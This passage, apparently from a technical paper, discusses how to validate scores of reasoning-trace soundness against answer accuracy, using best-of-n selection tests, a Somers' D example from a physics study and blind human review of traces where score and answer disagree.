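If a score is used to pick the correct answer from several attempts, any disagreement with accuracy is a fault. The right test is to take the highest-scoring attempt for each question and compare the accuracy of these picks with that of random picks. If a model is right in 60% of its attempts, picking with a useless score will also give about 60% accuracy.

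If a score is meant to measure soundness, it matters which way it disagrees with the correctness of the answer. A sound and complete argument that starts from a correct reading of the problem can't end in a wrong answer. So when a trace has a perfect soundness score and a wrong answer, either the scoring missed an error or the answer key is wrong. A fairly high score can still be reasonable for a wrong answer if the trace has only one mistake. A low score with a right answer is harder to interpret. It may reflect an unusual method or unfamiliar wording, or a real flaw that checking the answer can't reveal.

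In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, all 83 solutions with wrong answers contained a false step, but so did 24 of the 154 with right answers. Even a perfect detector of false steps would therefore have a Somers' D of only 130 / 154, or 0.84, against accuracy. A score with a D of 1 would rank those 24 solutions above every solution with a wrong answer, even though both groups contain false steps.

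A mismatch between accuracy and a score that compares two traces by the same model can reveal a problem in the data, even though accuracy isn't a standard for judging that kind of score. For example, GPT-5-mini's maze traces were nearly identical but had almost no correct answers, probably because responses were missing.

Researchers can have people read a random sample of the traces where score and answer disagree, without telling them the score. If most of the low-scoring traces with right answers have real flaws, the score is detecting bad reasoning that checking the answer would miss. CaSE's results on bug detection fit this description, because its scores matched the experts' judgments of the reasoning far better than they predicted the answers. If the readers find no more flaws in low-scoring traces with right answers than in high-scoring ones with right answers, the disagreement comes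 from errors in the score.
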